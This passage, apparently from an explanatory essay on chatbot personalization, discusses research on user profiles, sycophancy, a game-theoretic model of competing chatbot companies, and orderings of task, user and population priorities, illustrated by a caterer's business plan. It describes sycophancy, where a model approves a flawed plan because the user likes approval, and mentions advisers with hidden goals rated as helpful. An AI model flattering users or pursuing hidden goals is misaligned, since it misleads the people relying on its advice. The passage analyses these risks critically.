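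The design gave past conversations an advantage, because a separate step first decided whether the question needed them, while the profile was always in the prompt. Some of the apparent safety of past conversations may come from that check. If so, that is a reason to run a similar check before adding the profile to the prompt.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. In a regression on a smaller sample, the profile lowered the share of useful options by about 5.5 points, far less than the 38 in the table. The sycophancy score compares each answer with a general one, so adaptation that a user would welcome can count as sycophancy. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 percent of answers reversed too. A user asking which of two holidays would suit her would want that, but it would be a failure if she had asked which of two medicines works. The researchers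 accept that some of these changes may be desirable, depending on what the system is for.

Models also differ greatly in how well they avoid irrelevant details when given a profile. GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11, so a profile doesn't have to make a model include such details.

Telling a model to think first about whether it needs the profile only partly helped. With both kinds of information in the prompt, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91. But GPT-5.4-mini's score for useful options rose only from 39 to 45, compared with 87 when it had no user information. Evidently, a profile can still shape a model's answer after the model stops mentioning it. It would be safer to work out the substance of an answer without the profile, then use the profile only for the wording.

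A single setting for each user isn't enough, because the effects of personalization also depend on the chatbot's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that personal information made all of them more emotionally validating, but its effect on their judgment varied. In some cases, models used what they knew about a user to challenge the user's framing of a problem. When acting as peers, they became more open to the user's position and gave up their own more often when the user's objections drew on personal details.

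### Can competition protect users?

All these proposals rely on a developer who wants to serve users well. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead models a game between users and companies that have goals of their own. Each company first commits to how its chatbot will behave. Each user then picks the chatbot that serves her best, talks to it and decides what to do. A company can set a different policy for each user in the personalized version of the game, but must use the same policy for everyone in the anonymous version.

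Suppose two companies offer chatbots to our caterer and a rival caterer, who both need the same information to make a good decision. The first company gains 1 point if our caterer decides well and 2 points if her rival stays undecided. The second company has the same payoffs with the caterers swapped. If the chatbots are anonymous, telling one caterer the truth means telling both. Each company then gets 1 point if the caterers learn the truth and 2 if they don't, so both companies keep quiet and neither caterer learns anything.

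With personalization, the first company can tell only our caterer the truth and hope for 3 points. The second company does the same for her rival. Both caterers now get the truth, and each company gets 1 point instead of 2. Competition has forced the companies to serve users even though both companies score lower.

The general result needs a condition called weak market alignment. Let F(j, i) measure how much company j likes what user i does. Leaving out constants and small errors, the condition is

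company j's payoff = Σᵢ λ(j, i) · F(j, i)

user i's payoff = Σⱼ w(j, i) · F(j, i)

where no weight is negative. Each company's interest therefore splits into separate parts for separate users, and each user's interest is a mixture of what the companies want from her. No single company has to be on her side.

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, every user then does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned chatbot that knew only what the companies all know. If she were doing worse, any company could offer her that ideal chatbot, and she would switch to it without affecting other users. In an equilibrium no company gains by changing its policy, so the switch can't raise F(j, i) for any company that cares about her. Her payoff is a positive mixture of those same terms, so it can't rise either. But the ideal chatbot would raise it, so she can't have been doing worse.

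The condition fails if the companies' interests all conflict with the user's in the same way. If every lender wants the caterer to borrow and she would be better off without a loan, no positive mixture of their interests matches hers. With only one company, personalization could have the opposite effect, since a monopolist can tailor what it reveals to exploit each user.

The proof also assumes that users recognize which chatbot serves them best. That is optimistic, because people in the earlier experiment rated advisers with a hidden goal as helpful. The proof also assumes that a user's payoff depends only on her own action, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for other people her action affects, such as the caterer's waiters.

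To test whether the condition is realistic, the researchers used opinion surveys, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. A weighted mixture of several models' answers matched each group better than the best single model or a plain average, and adding models improved the fit. This suggests that a varied market could cover many points of view. But the models weren't competing, and the "users" were whole groups, so the test provides little evidence about individuals.

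### Three orders for one business plan

The caterer's four possible answers can now show what each order of priority does. A and D are blunt, B and C are warm, and only A and B find the overdraft. Putting the task first means choosing

the answer with the highest S_user(x, y, u) among those with S_task(x, y) ≥ τ

where τ is a pass mark. If τ is 1, only A and B pass, and the caterer's taste picks A. Putting the user or the population first means taking the answers with the highest user or population score and using the task score only to break ties.

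With her original tastes, the user-first order also picks A, because A and D tie and A finds the error. The two orders pick different answers once her taste conflicts with the task. Suppose her history shows she also likes approval, which adds 0.2 to any answer that calls the plan sound. D now scores 0.86, and A still has 0.66.

| Order | Her original tastes | If she also likes approval |
|---|---|---|
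| Task first, style left to the user | A | A |
| User first | A | D |
| Population default first | B | B |

A developer who tested only the first case wouldn't learn which of the first two orders a system follows.

**If the task comes first**, the chatbot finds the overdraft for every user and still answers the caterer in the tone she wants. She can also correct the chatbot if her customers have agreed to pay in advance, and the right answer then changes because the facts have changed.

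The weakness of this order is that someone has to write the criteria. Under the earlier rubric that gave 1 point in 9 to an encouraging tone, A scores 8/9, so a pass mark of 1 would rule it out and she would get the warm page. Criteria that decide what passes should therefore exclude matters of taste. Legal and other shared limits also have to come before the task, because if she asked how to hide income from the tax office, a rubric could grade the scheme on how well it works. If she asked for a birthday toast, there is little to check, so taste decides most of it.

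**Putting the user first** respects the caterer's right to run her own business and serves people whose tastes the majority doesn't share. It is the right order when she is choosing between two menu designs that would work equally well. But under this order her liking for approval counts as a reason to approve, so she gets D when she most needs A. Her waiters and her bank also have no say.

**Putting the population default first** gives the caterer accurate feedback only because the task score breaks the tie between B and C. It also gives a warm tone to the 30 percent of people who prefer a blunt one. A default is still necessary for new users and for decisions that have to be the same for everyone, but neither reason applies to the caterer, who has asked for two blunt sentences that nobody else will read.
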